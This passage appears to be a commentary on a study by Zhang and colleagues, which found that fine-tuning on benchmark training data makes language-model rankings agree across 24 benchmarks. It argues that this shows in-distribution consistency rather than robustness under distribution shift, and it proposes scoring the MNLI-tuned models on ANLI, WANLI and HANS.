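Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on each benchmark's own training data makes model rankings more alike across benchmarks, which seems encouraging for forecasting. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The ranking on Natural Questions had little in common with the others when the models were tested without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning raised its average Kendall's tau with them from 0.23 to 0.74. A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, and for 93% within one model family.

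Fine-tuning also restored a link between pre-training and benchmark performance. Base models that predicted general text better before fine-tuning tended to score higher on the benchmarks afterwards. A developer with labelled examples for a new task can therefore use general measures of quality to choose which model to fine-tune. Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks with anomalies, such as more than 20% of models not improving after fine-tuning, so the relationship may be somewhat weaker on tasks like these.

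Every score in this study comes from a model fine-tuned for the benchmark it was tested on, so the scores measure ID performance, not OOD robustness. They show that a model that learns one task well from labelled examples usually learns others well too. But the rankings would be just as consistent if all 61 models relied heavily on word overlap after training on MNLI.

The researchers already have what they need to test directly whether the MNLI ranking holds under a shift. Their 24 benchmarks include both MNLI and ANLI, so they have 61 models fine-tuned on MNLI and a differently collected test set for the same task. They could score those models on ANLI without further training, although the way people selected the ANLI examples would complicate the result. Adding WANLI and HANS would show whether the ranking holds more widely.
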